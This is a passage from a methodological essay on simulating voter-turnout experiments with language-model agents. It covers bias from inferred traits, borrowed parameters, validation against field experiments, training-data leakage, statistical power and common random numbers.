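Of the 6 points in the simulated effect, 5 come from replacing some occasional voters with regular ones. The error can also make a helpful message appear to lower turnout. If the message seems to come from a campaign that targets people who rarely vote, the model might treat the nurse as a regular voter only 40% of the time. Simulated turnout would then be 51%, which is 4 points lower than without the message.

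Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this problem user drift. Let $L$ stand for the traits in the prompt, $x$ for the unstated ones and $a$ for whether the agent gets the message. Simulated turnout is then

$$E(Y\mid a,L)=\sum_x E(Y\mid a,x,L)\,P(x\mid a,L)$$

Random assignment in a field experiment makes the last term the same with and without the message. But in a simulation, that term can depend on $a$, so the comparison resembles one between people who happened to get a message and people who didn't.

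Some of the model's inferences from the message are valid. A real nurse who learns that six friends are voting may conclude that the election is important and vote for that reason, which is part of the message's effect. But the message cannot change anything settled before it arrived, such as whether she voted last time.

Lin and colleagues use such fixed facts to test for drift. In one experiment, they gave six models the age and sex of 100 survey respondents and showed each simulated person a statement favouring one answer to a political question. They then asked about traits that the statement should not affect, including race, citizenship and party. The answers differed substantially depending on which statement the simulated person had read.

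Part of that difference is noise. Lin and colleagues ran most models 30 times per person and condition. With that many runs, the frequency of a trait that half the people have would differ between conditions by about 10 percentage points on average, even without any drift. Some of the questions were also about other political opinions, which a leading statement might shift in real people too. But the measured drift fell when the researchers added relevant details to the profiles, which is harder to explain by noise or by realistic shifts in opinion.

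More capable models may not solve the problem, because drift comes from skill at inferring what a prompt leaves out. In Lin and colleagues' simulation of users discussing films with a chatbot, the two smallest and oldest models drifted very little. In the survey experiment, however, the smallest model drifted most.

Researchers could easily add a similar test to LLM-SocioPol. After showing the message, they could ask some of the simulated users whether they had voted in the previous election, then ask the same users in the run without a message. If more users reported having voted in the treated run, the message would have changed their simulated backgrounds.

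### Adding details and revealing the experiment

Stating more facts in both prompts can reduce drift by leaving the model less to fill in, but the effect depends on which facts are added. In the survey experiment, adding region, income, education and marital status increased drift for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. This suggests that profiles for mobilization studies should prioritize voting record over occupation.

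But stating a fact in a prompt also draws the simulated person's attention to it. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of the product competing with Coca-Cola, the simulated customers always bought Coke if it cost the same or less and never if it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, the researchers gradually expanded the profiles from 14 characteristics to 30, and the predictions improved at first and then got worse.

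LLM-SocioPol's fixed political stance involves the same trade-off. The reminder that User 16 "rarely votes" limits drift but can hide a real effect.

Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity in prompts such as "Her friends plan to vote. How likely is she to vote?" This could be a question about people whose friends happen to vote, or about what would happen if someone arranged for her to see her friends' names. The two questions have different answers, and no model, however good, can give both in response to the same prompt. The argument does not establish how large the error is. A model could learn to assume the second meaning, but most of its training text describes events that nobody randomised.

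The researchers therefore told the models that the price had been drawn at random. This reduced the average error for every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still far too large for setting prices. The new prompt also asked the model to predict a customer's behaviour as an expert, whereas the old one had asked it to play the customer. Some of the improvement may come from that change, since asking for a forecast seems to work better than role-play in other studies.

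Revealing the design helped more when the model was also fine-tuned on the human survey. On product types left out of the training, the error was 13.4 points with the ordinary prompt and 11.3 with the one that revealed the design. When the researchers mixed in irrelevant records of Amazon purchases, the errors were 23.3 and 12.0. Labeling the experimental data apparently helped the model ignore the rest.

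This remedy only partly works in a simulated network. A researcher can truthfully state in the prompt that a lottery decides who sees the message, but not that a lottery decides which friends vote, because that depends mostly on the friends' own habits. Every post about a friend's plans therefore raises the same ambiguity.

### Numbers borrowed from another population

The second condition concerns the people the simulation represents. Modellers seldom have every number they need for that population, so they take some from elsewhere. In *Causal Inference Using Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula*, Murray, Robins and colleagues (2015) tested the consequences by simulating three cohorts of 100,000 people with HIV and a treatment that had no effect. The cohorts followed the same causal rules and differed only in how common two factors were: an unknown one associated with death, and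 a known one that changed over time and confounded the effect of treatment.

The researchers compared an agent-based model with the parametric g-formula, a statistical method that also works by simulation. To use the g-formula, an analyst fits an equation for each variable to data from one population, assigns the treatment to everyone or no one, uses the equations to simulate the population over time, and averages the outcomes. The main difference is that the g-formula takes all its numbers from the population it describes, while an agent-based model can combine numbers from many sources and so produce estimates for places with little data.

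The agent-based model and the parametric g-formula were both correct when every input came from the target cohort. *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference* (2017), the full study by the same five researchers, reports that the agent-based model got the death rate wrong whenever any input came from another population, and that it often found an effect where there was none.

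An invented example shows how a useless treatment can appear to work or to do harm. In both a city and a town, people who are interested in politics have an 80% chance of voting, and everyone else has a 20% chance. A reminder raises interested people's chance of following the news from 60% to 80% but doesn't affect whether anyone votes. Uninterested people have a 20% chance of following the news with or without the reminder. Half the people in the city are interested in politics, compared with a fifth of those in the town.

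A modeller wants to simulate the town but cannot measure interest. She counts how many people there follow the news, and takes the turnout rates for people who do and don't follow it from a study in the city.

| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| City: turnout of people who follow the news | 65% | 68% |
| City: turnout of everyone else | 40% | 32% |
| Town: share who follow the news | 28% | 32% |
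| Town: simulated turnout | 47% | 43.5% |
| Town: true turnout | 32% | 32% |

The simulation overestimates turnout without the reminder by 15 points, and it predicts that the reminder lowers turnout by 3.5 points when it actually has no effect. The city's figures are correct, but how reliably following the news indicates interest depends on how many people are interested. In the city, the same calculation would give 50% turnout with or without the reminder, so testing the model there would not reveal the problem.

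Nearly everything a language model contributes to a simulation comes from text by people from many countries and years, and nobody can list which population each pattern came from. LLM-SocioPol combines traits from 1994, follow links from Twitter and a language model of the 2020s to represent Facebook users in 2010. The research on HIV shows that a correct causal diagram would not be enough to remove the resulting error, but it does not show how large that error is.

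Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, point out that Murray's simulated patients did not influence each other, so the model was closer to a microsimulation, which simulates individuals separately over time. Adding interaction requires more assumptions, and small errors in the inputs can grow as the simulation runs. In the earlier formula for feedback between users, the total effect is $d/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the feedback rate. Overestimating $c$ by 0.1 inflates the total by 25% if the true rate is 0.5 and doubles it if the true rate is 0.8.

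One way to find such assumptions is to write down the experiment that the simulation is supposed to replace. *Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models*, by Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, recommends this for effects that spread between people. For LLM-SocioPol, the experiment to write down is the 2010 Facebook experiment. Each difference between the simulation and that experiment, such as the simulation's 30 rounds of messages instead of a single day, is an assumption that needs to be justified.

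### Different rules can produce the same pattern

A simulation may reproduce a known result for the wrong reason. In a simulated city, Liu and colleagues measured segregation by how much faster white households left a neighbourhood than Black households did. If 6% of white households and 4% of Black households leave in each period, the gap is 2 points. The gap rises to 4 points if either white departures increase to 8% or Black departures fall to 2%. A policy to persuade white households to stay would address the first change but not the second.

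Two spillover rules can produce the same turnout at one level of coverage and different turnout at every other level. Suppose everyone has ten friends and a lottery decides who gets a message. Under the first rule, each friend who gets the message adds 0.2 percentage points to a person's chance of voting. Under the second, friends add nothing unless at least six of them get the message, in which case they add 2.65 points in total.

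| Share of people who get the message | Spillover, each friend counts | Spillover, six friends needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.40 pp | 0.02 pp |
| 50% | 1.00 pp | 1.00 pp |
| 100% | 2.00 pp | 2.65 pp |

A simulator using either rule would match the average spillover in an experiment with 50% coverage. Researchers could tell the rules apart by comparing people who have three treated friends with people who have seven. The 2010 Facebook experiment did not allow this comparison, because almost all of nearly every user's friends had received the message.

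Liu and colleagues also record what each agent does to check whether the supposed steps occurred. In a simulation of group polarization, some rules made agents discuss more without making their opinions more extreme, so more discussion could not fully explain the polarization there. Researchers can use such records to rule out an explanation within the simulation, but Liu and colleagues say that testing whether real people follow the surviving one still requires human data.

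### The questions in order of difficulty

How much each of the four conditions matters depends on the question. Each row below adds a requirement to the ones above it, except that a simulation can rank two messages without estimating the size of either effect correctly.

| Question | What the simulation must get right |
|---|---|
| Which of two messages works better? | Errors of similar size for both messages |
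| How large is the effect? | The strength of people's response |
| Who responds? | The strength of the response in each group |
| How far does the effect spread? | Who knows whom, and how much they influence each other |
| What happens if everyone gets the message? | Influence at levels that no experiment has covered, and reactions from outside the network |
| What happens in another election or country? | Every difference that affects the response |
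| What would a treatment too harmful to test do? | All of this, with no experiment on the treatment to check against |

Ranking messages is the easiest task for a simulation because an error shared by all of them cancels out. Suppose two messages raise turnout by 0.4 and 0.1 percentage points. A simulator that overestimates both effects by 3 points still ranks the messages correctly, but one that overestimates the better message's effect by 3 points and the worse one's by 3.4 reverses the order. The errors are most likely to be similar when the messages have the same length, format and position in the prompt, and imply the same things about the recipient. Two slogans might meet these conditions, but a slogan and a list of friends who plan to vote do not, because only the list suggests what kind of friends the recipient has. Even rankings can fail badly, as when GPT-4o-mini favoured some higher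 grocery prices over lower ones.

When a simulation estimates the size of an effect, errors don't cancel, so any drift in the agents' unstated traits biases the estimate. The large errors in the vaccination trials show how serious this bias can be when a model simulates people one at a time. Researchers could multiply the simulated effects by a correction factor, but they would need experiments on similar messages to estimate that factor.

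To show who responds to a message, a simulation must estimate the effect correctly for each group, and a correct average is little help. Drift makes this harder if the message changes what the model infers about some people more than others. The model has to fill in much more about someone whose profile says only "age 19, student" than about someone with a long voting record, so the student may appear more persuadable simply because his profile contains less information.

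To predict how far an effect spreads, a simulation must identify the people who respond, connect them to the right friends, and make those friends react by the right amount. Errors at these three steps multiply, so overestimating by 20% at each step makes the predicted spillover 73% too high.

A simulation has the most to offer at full coverage, but the two rules for friends' influence gave different answers at 100% coverage even though they agreed at 50%. Outsiders may also react. A party that sees its opponent's supporters getting reminders can send its own, and journalists may report on a message that reaches the whole country. Changing a feed for every user raises the same difficulty.

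Applying a causal conclusion from one population to another, such as voters in a different election or country, is called transport. The calculation is simple when the relevant differences between the populations are known and measured. If a reminder raises turnout by 2 points among occasional voters and does nothing for others, its average effect is 0.6 points where 30% of people are occasional voters and 0.2 points where 10% are. This assumes that the effect within each group is the same in both places. The earlier example of the town shows what can happen when a relevant difference is not measured.

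A turnout simulator that fits one midterm could also mispredict the next, and its users would find out only after the votes were counted. Calibration, adjusting a model until it matches known results, only partly solves this problem. *Using Observational Data to Calibrate Simulation Models* (2018), a paper on health models, warns that matching a model to randomised trials may not be enough if no trials exist for the population in question.

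Some treatments would be wrong to test on voters, such as a false announcement that the election has moved to Wednesday. A simulation may be the only way to test such a message because it harms nobody, but this is also where its results are hardest to trust. Training texts contain many warnings about messages like this but few measurements of their effects. A model may also refuse to play a deceived voter, or play one cautiously. In Lin and colleagues' political survey, leading statements had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers attribute mainly to its training to stay neutral on sensitive topics. A simulated effect of zero could therefore mean that the false announcement is harmless, or that the model did not respond as a deceived voter would.

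Researchers could partly check the simulation against milder treatments that are ethical to test, such as polling-place instructions that differ in clarity. If it predicted those effects well, its estimate for the false announcement would deserve more attention. The simulation could reasonably help election officials decide which false messages to prepare for first, since little is lost by preparing for a harmless one, but it could not show that a message is safe to ignore.

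### Whether field experiments transport any better

Defenders of simulation can reply that field experiments don't provide certainty about the next election either. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the political scientist Kevin Munger writes that he has come to doubt the value of one-off field experiments on online behaviour because "the knowledge they generate decays too rapidly". Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, so the experiment on chronological feeds, which ran in 2020, was already out of date when it was published in 2023. No one can repeat it on the old platform. If researchers then apply the result to today's platform by intuition, Munger argues, the rigour of the original study is only for show.

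Decision-makers also cannot always wait for local evidence. *Causal Inference Across Space and Time* (2017), a commentary on Murray's work, notes that they often need estimates of causal effects. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (Kang, 2026) compares replacing people with simulated personas to moving a study from New York to Jakarta, where nobody would expect identical results.

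The reply corrects an unfair comparison, because a campaign planning its next election without a simulation would have to rely on an old experiment on different voters. Such an experiment can mislead badly, as the result of the milder Michigan letter would have in 2014. A simulation could in principle do better, because its prompts can describe the new candidates, the closeness of the race and the recipients' voting records.

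But a simulation can also be out of date, since its language model learns from text written before its training ended. Researchers must also show that its agents ever behaved like real people. An old experiment measured real people's behaviour, so the remaining question is what has changed since. For the Facebook message, the old experiment was much more accurate. Using the 2010 estimate to predict the direct effect in 2012 would have given an error of about 0.15 points, compared with 3.7 for LLM-SocioPol's estimate.

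Experimental results transfer poorly from one election to another, so campaigns need better ways to adjust them, and a simulation might provide one. Suppose an experiment found that a message raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points at the last election, while a simulator gives an effect of 4 points for that election and 3 for the next. A campaign could apply the simulated drop of a quarter to the experimental result and predict an effect of 0.3 points. This assumes that the simulator exaggerates the effect by the same factor for both elections, which a campaign could check only with experiments from at least two elections.

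## How to check a simulation against experiments

Researchers defend simulated societies with four kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: the agents behave believably, the simulation reproduces an election result, it tracks public opinion over time, or it gives the same treatment effects as experiments on people. Most published simulations are backed by the weaker kinds.

### Believable agents

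Larooij and Törnberg examined how researchers had validated 35 simulations in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen of the papers offered only subjective evidence, and another seven used objective evidence only as support. Some researchers judged the agents' behaviour themselves, some paid crowd workers to do it, and some used a language model. Twelve papers used data from real people as a main check. Most drew their conclusions from a single run.

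Larooij and Törnberg apply the standard of operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Many social media simulations are meant to test feed algorithms, but their builders check whether the posts read like real ones. An algorithm's effect depends on when and how users react to each other, which cannot be judged from the style of their posts. Similarly, a turnout simulator could produce perfectly realistic posts while its users respond ten times too strongly to a message.

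Comparing a simulation's numbers with experimental results can reveal errors that a reader would miss. A simulation in OASIS, the framework later used for the news-feed experiments, reproduced the herd effect, in which people are more likely to approve of a comment that already has a like. The effect was recognisable but stronger among the agents than among people.

### Election results

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the 2024 US presidential election in seven swing states, with 1,000 agents per state. Each agent received a profile based on census and religion data and a summary of the candidates' policies. The agents did not interact, and each returned probabilities of voting for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, and someone else or nobody.

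The simulation predicted the winner correctly in six of the seven states, but had Harris winning Nevada by 0.17 percentage points. Trump won all seven, so always predicting Trump would have been more accurate. Small changes to the prompt also changed the results substantially. In Pennsylvania, simulated support for Harris ranged from 36.2% to 58.6% across eight neutral versions of the background text.

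A further test in Georgia shows that predicting the right winner is weak evidence that a simulation predicts the effect of a message correctly. In that test, Zhou and colleagues replaced the neutral briefing with one that was negative about Harris.

| Model | Briefing | Trump | Harris | Someone else or nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max (April 2024) | Neutral | 49.6% | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen-Max (April 2024) | Negative about Harris | 58.4% | 29.4% | 12.2% |
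| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Neutral | 42.5% | 40.9% | 16.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Negative about Harris | 41.6% | 34.4% | 24.0% |

With the neutral briefing, both models correctly predicted that Trump would win Georgia, but the effects of the negative briefing differed between them. In Qwen-Max, most of the support that Harris lost went to Trump, whose share rose by 8.9 points. In DeepSeek, Trump's share fell by 0.9 points, and the voters Harris lost chose other candidates or stayed at home. The two simulations would therefore give a campaign opposite answers about whether attacks win voters over or put them off voting, even though both predicted the right winner.

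### Opinion trends

Matching a trend is harder than matching one result. In *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*, Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) simulated 1,000 Twitter users during each of three movements: MeToo, the reaction to the overturning of Roe v. Wade, and Black Lives Matter. GPT-3.5 played the 300 most active or influential users, and a formula updated the opinions of the other 700. For each movement, they tuned the formula on one event and tested the simulation on a later one.

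For MeToo, five formulas for how people influence each other all gave correlations between 0.61 and 0.72 between simulated and real average opinion. Each simulation had only 14 steps, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Yet the formulas predict different effects from an intervention. In one, users ignore opinions too far from their own, while in another, such opinions push them further away. Showing people posts from the other side would therefore do nothing under the first formula and backfire under the second.

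The correlations varied much more for the other movements, from −0.08 to 0.76 for Roe v. Wade. A trend can therefore be evidence against some formulas, but several wrong ones may still fit it.

The individual predictions for MeToo also look better than they are. GPT-3.5 matched users' stances 97% of the time, but nearly all the posts took the same side. Its F1 score, which here weights the supportive, neutral and opposing categories equally, was 0.34 out of 1, while a program that called every post supportive could get 0.33.

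### How a wrong effect can survive

Suppose a turnout simulator produces realistic posts, the correct turnout of 50% and the correct rise in voting intentions during October. One line of its program makes anyone who reads a reminder 0.4 percentage points more likely to vote. If someone changes that number to 4, a run without reminders stays the same because it never uses that line. Comparing that run with real posts, turnout or opinion trends therefore cannot reveal the error.

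A simulator can match turnout in a real election that included reminders and still get the effect of those reminders wrong. If everyone gets a reminder, the simulator can produce 50% turnout from a baseline of 49.6% and a reminder effect of 0.4 percentage points, or from a baseline of 46% and an effect of 4 points. An experiment can distinguish between these because it also measures turnout among people who got no reminder.

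| Evidence | Errors it can expose | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Believable behaviour | Absurd posts or actions | Almost any wrong number |
| Election result | Wrong level of support or turnout | Wrong response to a message |
| Opinion trend | Wrong direction or speed of change | Wrong cause of the change |
| Experimental effects | Wrong response to the tested treatments | Wrong response to other treatments |

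### A procedure for testing a simulator

A convincing test requires several experiments and a simulator that its designers can no longer adjust:

1. Decide what the simulation is for and how large an error that purpose allows.
2. Divide the available experiments into a calibration set and a test set, keeping each election entirely in one set.
3. Adjust the simulator using only the calibration set, then fix the language model, prompts, network and number of runs.
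4. Register a numerical prediction, with a margin of error, for every effect in the test set. The test set should consist of experiments whose results the language model cannot have read.
5. Collect rival forecasts: no effect, the judgement of experts who read the same description, and a simple regression fitted to the calibration set.
6. Compare all the forecasts with the results, and publish the failures too.

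Splitting one experiment's participants between the two sets would make the test too easy, because both sets would share the same message and election. The regression can be as simple as predicting a message's effect from its type and the turnout of people who didn't get it. If a simulator with 20,000 agents can't beat this regression, its extra detail has not improved its forecasts. In the vaccination trials, regressions usually did at least as well as the fine-tuned language models.

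The predictions should also cover several models and prompt wordings. Liu and colleagues wrote 26 versions of each behavioural rule in their public-goods game. For a rule about disliking unequal outcomes, half the versions had the opposite of the predicted effect. Another rule was to contribute what the agent expected others to contribute. Its effect fell from 12 percentage points to about 4 when the same sentence moved from the end of the agent's profile to near the start. Repeating a single prompt would not have revealed either problem. In a voting simulation, researchers should vary the text around the message but keep the message fixed, since its wording is part of the treatment.

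Researchers are increasingly calling for such checks, as in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, is a consensus list of what researchers should disclose. Disclosure helps others repeat a simulation, but it doesn't make the predictions accurate.

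### Replicating first, then predicting

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tested part of this procedure on games about cooperation. They adjusted GPT-4o agents until the agents reproduced the results of known experiments, then used them to predict the results of new ones.

In the first game, a bystander could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had refused to share. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the bystander. People entrusted more to bystanders who had punished the selfish player. The simplest agents could not reproduce this because they all punished. Agents given different personalities did not all punish, and asking them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with made them trust punishers more.

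Cross and colleagues count an effect as replicated if it is statistically significant and has the same direction as in people. The agents met that standard, although punishing raised the amount entrusted by 9 percentage points among agents and 16 among people. The standard is too lenient for a simulation, because researchers can add agents until even a tiny effect is significant. LLM-SocioPol's social message would also meet it, even though its effect was ten times too large.

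The second experiment let players gossip about each other and exclude people who contributed too little to a common pot. The agents from the first game reproduced three of six findings. With an added prompt about maximising long-term earnings, they reproduced five. A prompt about emotions made them contribute less when exclusion was possible, whereas people contributed more. Because the researchers chose the prompt after seeing which version fitted, the five matches are weaker evidence than five predictions registered in advance. The revised agents still reproduced the findings of the first game, which is some evidence for them.

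Cross and colleagues then made two new predictions: that punishment would fall from 65% to 49% if nobody else could learn of it, and that a discussion before each round would raise contributions. They had not yet done the most informative part of the procedure, which is to test such predictions on people.

### Results the model has already read

Leakage occurs when a model being tested can use information it should not have. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which the test material itself is in the training data, from memorization, in which the model repeats its training text instead of applying general patterns it has learned. Either could make a simulator look accurate on an old experiment even if it is useless for predicting a new one.

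The 2010 Facebook result is hard to use as a check because it is famous. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes experiments that put selected texts into a model's training data. The model almost completely forgot test questions that made up only a small part of the data, but repeating a text made the model more likely to reproduce it later. A model may therefore retain little about an obscure field experiment, but it probably retains a lot about one described in textbooks, newspapers and hundreds of papers.

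One way to test for leakage is to ask the language model for the result without running the simulation. *ReplicationBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce astrophysics papers, includes a version in which the agents cannot run code and have to guess. They guessed correctly less than 9% of the time, though its researchers warn that contamination could be higher than this suggests. For the Facebook experiment, researchers could describe the design to the model and ask for the result. If it answered "0.39 percentage points" or "340,000 votes", its training data almost certainly included a description of the study.

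A wrong answer would not rule out leakage, so other tests are useful:

- Change the platform's name and the year but leave the message and voters the same. A large change in the predicted effect could mean that the model had recognised the study, although the new details might also change what it assumes about the voters.
- Compare accuracy on famous and obscure experiments with similar designs.
- Compare accuracy on results published before and after the model's training ended.

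The strongest protection against results already being in a model's training data is to predict an experiment that has not yet produced any. Zhou and colleagues similarly chose the 2024 election over the 2020 one because their models predated the 2024 vote.

LLM-SocioPol clearly did not copy the size of the Facebook effect. This would be hard for a model that plays one voter at a time, even if it had memorized the number, because no single answer on a scale from 0 to 4 expresses a rise of 0.39 points in average turnout. The direction of the effect is easier to copy, because if the model's training data included the finding that seeing friends' faces gets people to vote, it can make each agent slightly more willing to vote after seeing friends' names. Leakage is therefore a bigger threat to the simulator's main success, ranking the social message above the informational one, than to its estimate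 of the effect's size.

Researchers can also leak their knowledge of an experiment's result into the simulation. Shirani and Bayati knew the Facebook result when they built their simulator, as anyone simulating an old experiment would. Even careful designers may stop revising a prompt once the output seems to match the known result.

### What each measure can hide

Write $f_k$ for the forecast of effect $k$ and $b_k$ for the effect in the experiment, with $K$ effects in all. Four measures compare the two sets of numbers:

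- Sign agreement is the share of forecasts with the right direction.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the real effects. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- The calibration slope is $s$ in the best-fitting line $b_k=a+s f_k$. A slope of 0.1 means that the real effects differ by only a tenth as much as the forecasts.
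- The root-mean-square error is the typical size of a miss, with extra weight on large ones:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(f_k-b_k)^2}$$

Suppose four messages raise turnout by 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 4.8 percentage points. Each of the invented simulators below looks good on at least one measure.

| Forecasts (pp) | Right signs | Rank correlation | Calibration slope | RMSE (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
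| Ten times too large: 1, 4, 7, 48 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.1 | 21.9 |
| Three points too high: 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 7.8 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Weak messages in reverse order: 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 4.8 | 4 of 4 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| No effect: 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | – | – | 2.4 |

The simulator that overestimates every effect by three points has a perfect slope, because a constant error doesn't affect the slope, but it still does worse than a forecast of no effect. The simulator with the smallest error ranks the three weak messages in reverse order, so it would be the wrong choice for a campaign picking among them. Rank correlation detects this reversal, but it also falls when a simulator swaps two messages whose effects differ by a hundredth of a point.

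For a network simulation, researchers also need the ratio of spillover to direct effect. This ratio shows whether a message works mainly through its recipients or through their friends, but a simulation can get it right even if both effects are ten times too large. The ratio is also unstable when the direct effect is close to zero. If the spillover is 0.5 points, reducing the direct effect from 0.25 to 0.05 points raises the ratio from 2 to 10. Researchers should therefore register separate predictions for the two effects and their ratio.

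### Calibrating on 2010 and predicting 2012

Researchers could practice the procedure on the two Facebook experiments. This would not be a clean test, because both results were public before the models that LLM-SocioPol uses were trained.

Calibrating LLM-SocioPol on the 2010 experiment means multiplying its direct effect by 0.1 and its spillover by about 1.06. Researchers would then keep those factors and simulate the 2012 experiment, which had four groups of users who got the banner, the feed stories about friends who had voted, both, or neither. They could also update the simulation's political background. Jones and colleagues report that campaign spending rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to $7 billion in 2012. The share of Americans following election news closely rose from 49% in June 2010 to 72% in June 2012. Given these changes, a good simulator might estimate that fewer people were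 left to persuade.

| Effect to predict | Result in 2012 | Forecast of no effect | Forecast using the 2010 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner and stories, on the recipient (pp) | 0.24 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Banner, on each close friend (pp) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Stories, on each close friend (pp) | 0.01 | 0 | – |
| Spillover relative to direct effect | 2 | – | 2.9 |

*The 2010 forecast of the ratio assumes five close friends per user, as in 2012.*

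To beat the simple forecasts, the simulator would have to come within 0.15 points of the direct effect and within 0.10 points of the banner's effect on each close friend. Even then, the direct effect would be a weak test, because its 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points and would fit forecasts of both 0.1 and 0.4.

A more demanding test is whether the simulator reproduces the finding that the banner influenced close friends but the stories had no detectable effect on them. The 2010 experiment did not separate the two, so calibrating the simulator on it could not build in this result. If the simulator predicted that both spread equally, multiplying its spillovers by any factor would leave the two effects equal.

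The simulator could still reproduce the contrast for the wrong reason. LLM-SocioPol places its message directly above the voting question, while stories would appear among the posts in the feed. The banner might spread further only because its position has a stronger effect on the language model. Researchers could check this by swapping the two positions.

### Effects smaller than the noise

Even a perfect simulator could fail this test if its runs were too small. Suppose researchers compare two independent runs of 20,000 agents, one with the message and one without, and turnout is near 50% in both. The standard error of the difference is

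$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20{,}000}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{20{,}000}}=0.005$$

or 0.5 percentage points. That is larger than the Facebook effect of 0.39. If the simulated message had exactly that effect, the comparison would show a fall in turnout about 22% of the time and a statistically significant rise only about 12% of the time. Any significant rise would also have to be at least 0.98 points, two and a half times the true effect.

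To detect an effect of 0.39 points four times out of five, researchers would need about 260,000 agents per run, or 13 pairs of runs with 20,000 agents each. That is 26 runs, compared with 25 in Shirani and Bayati's whole study. To detect the 2012 effect of 0.24 points as reliably, researchers would need about 680,000 agents per run.

These figures assume that each run has its own randomly drawn population, or that each agent's vote is a coin toss. Using the same agents in both runs reduces the noise if most of them have firm habits. If half vote 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points. Influence between agents increases the noise, because one agent's chance decision can spread to others.

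### Sharing random numbers between runs

Researchers can reduce the noise much further by using the same random numbers in both runs. Suppose the program assigns each agent a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent votes if the number is below their probability of voting. If the message raises that probability from 50% to 50.39%, only agents with numbers between 0.5 and 0.5039 change their decision, about 78 of 20,000, and all of them switch to voting. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.5 percentage points to about 0.04.

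For $M$ pairs of runs, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the variance of the average difference as

$$\frac{1}{M}\bigl\{\text{Var}(Y^{(1)})+\text{Var}(Y^{(0)})-2\,\text{Cov}(Y^{(1)},Y^{(0)})\bigr\}$$

Here $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(0)}$ are turnout with and without the message. Using the same random numbers for both makes them rise and fall together, which increases their covariance and so reduces the variance of their difference.

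Starting both runs from the same random seed is not enough to give each user the same random numbers in both. A seed fixes a list of random numbers, which the program uses in order. If the message leads User 16 to write an extra reply, and the program uses one number to decide when that reply appears, every later user gets a different number than in the other run. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that paired runs quickly become uncorrelated after such a difference.

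Buffalo and colleagues calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "User 16, election day, vote", so the number stays the same whatever happened earlier. Researchers can test the program with a placebo that uses extra random numbers but changes nothing else. If the results differ from those of a run without the placebo, the two runs are not using the same random numbers for the same events.

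The modeller still has to decide which events count as the same with and without the message. If the message changes the order of User 16's feed, the modeller could assign a random number to the first post he reads, which treats chance as part of the reading session, or to a particular friend's post, which treats it as part of the friendship.

Language models make this harder because they add their own randomness. The random seeds that Shirani and Bayati list do not apply to the answers from OpenAI's models. Researchers could ask the model for a probability of voting, as Zhou and colleagues did, and have the program decide the vote with a random number shared by both runs in a pair. They would still need several pairs of runs, because the probabilities may vary between calls.

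## Testing study designs and sharpening real experiments with simulated data

A simulator that makes an effect look ten times too large can still be useful. Researchers can test a study design inside it, where they can check the design's result against the right answer. They can also combine simulated votes with votes from a smaller human sample, which corrects the exaggeration.

### Testing an estimator where the answer is known

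An estimator is a formula that turns an experiment's data into an estimate of an effect. In a simulator, researchers can measure the total effect by treating everyone and then no one. They can then simulate a feasible experiment and see how close an estimator gets to that effect.

Shirani and Bayati tested the difference in means this way, the usual comparison of treated and untreated users. In the staggered rollout of the social message, the estimate was 3.9 percentage points, while the total effect was 5.6. A larger experiment of the same kind would have the same shortfall of 1.7 points, or 30% of the total effect. Part of the shortfall may reflect the shorter exposure of users who joined late, but either way the estimate would mislead a platform that wanted the total effect.

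The 30% figure does not carry over to Facebook. If direct effect and spillover simply add up, the difference in means misses all of the spillover, which is 67% to 82% of the total effect in the Facebook estimates. The simulator correctly shows that the difference in means is too low, but it understates the size of the gap.

### Estimating the total effect without a map of the network

Shirani and colleagues had earlier proposed an estimator intended to recover the missing part without a record of who knows whom. It uses a rollout over time to estimate how average behaviour in one period depends on the average in the previous period and on the share of people treated.

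Suppose average turnout intention, in percent, follows the rule

$$m_{t+1}=20+0.5\,m_t+3\,p_{t+1}$$

where $p$ is the treated share. Without a message, the average stays at 40. Researchers who observe it at several levels of coverage can estimate the three numbers and then set $p$ to 1. The predicted average rises from 40 to 43, 44.5 and 45.25, and settles at 46, so the total effect is 6 points. If the carry-over from the previous period works through other people, treated and untreated users differ by only 3 points at any one time, and the difference in means finds half the effect.

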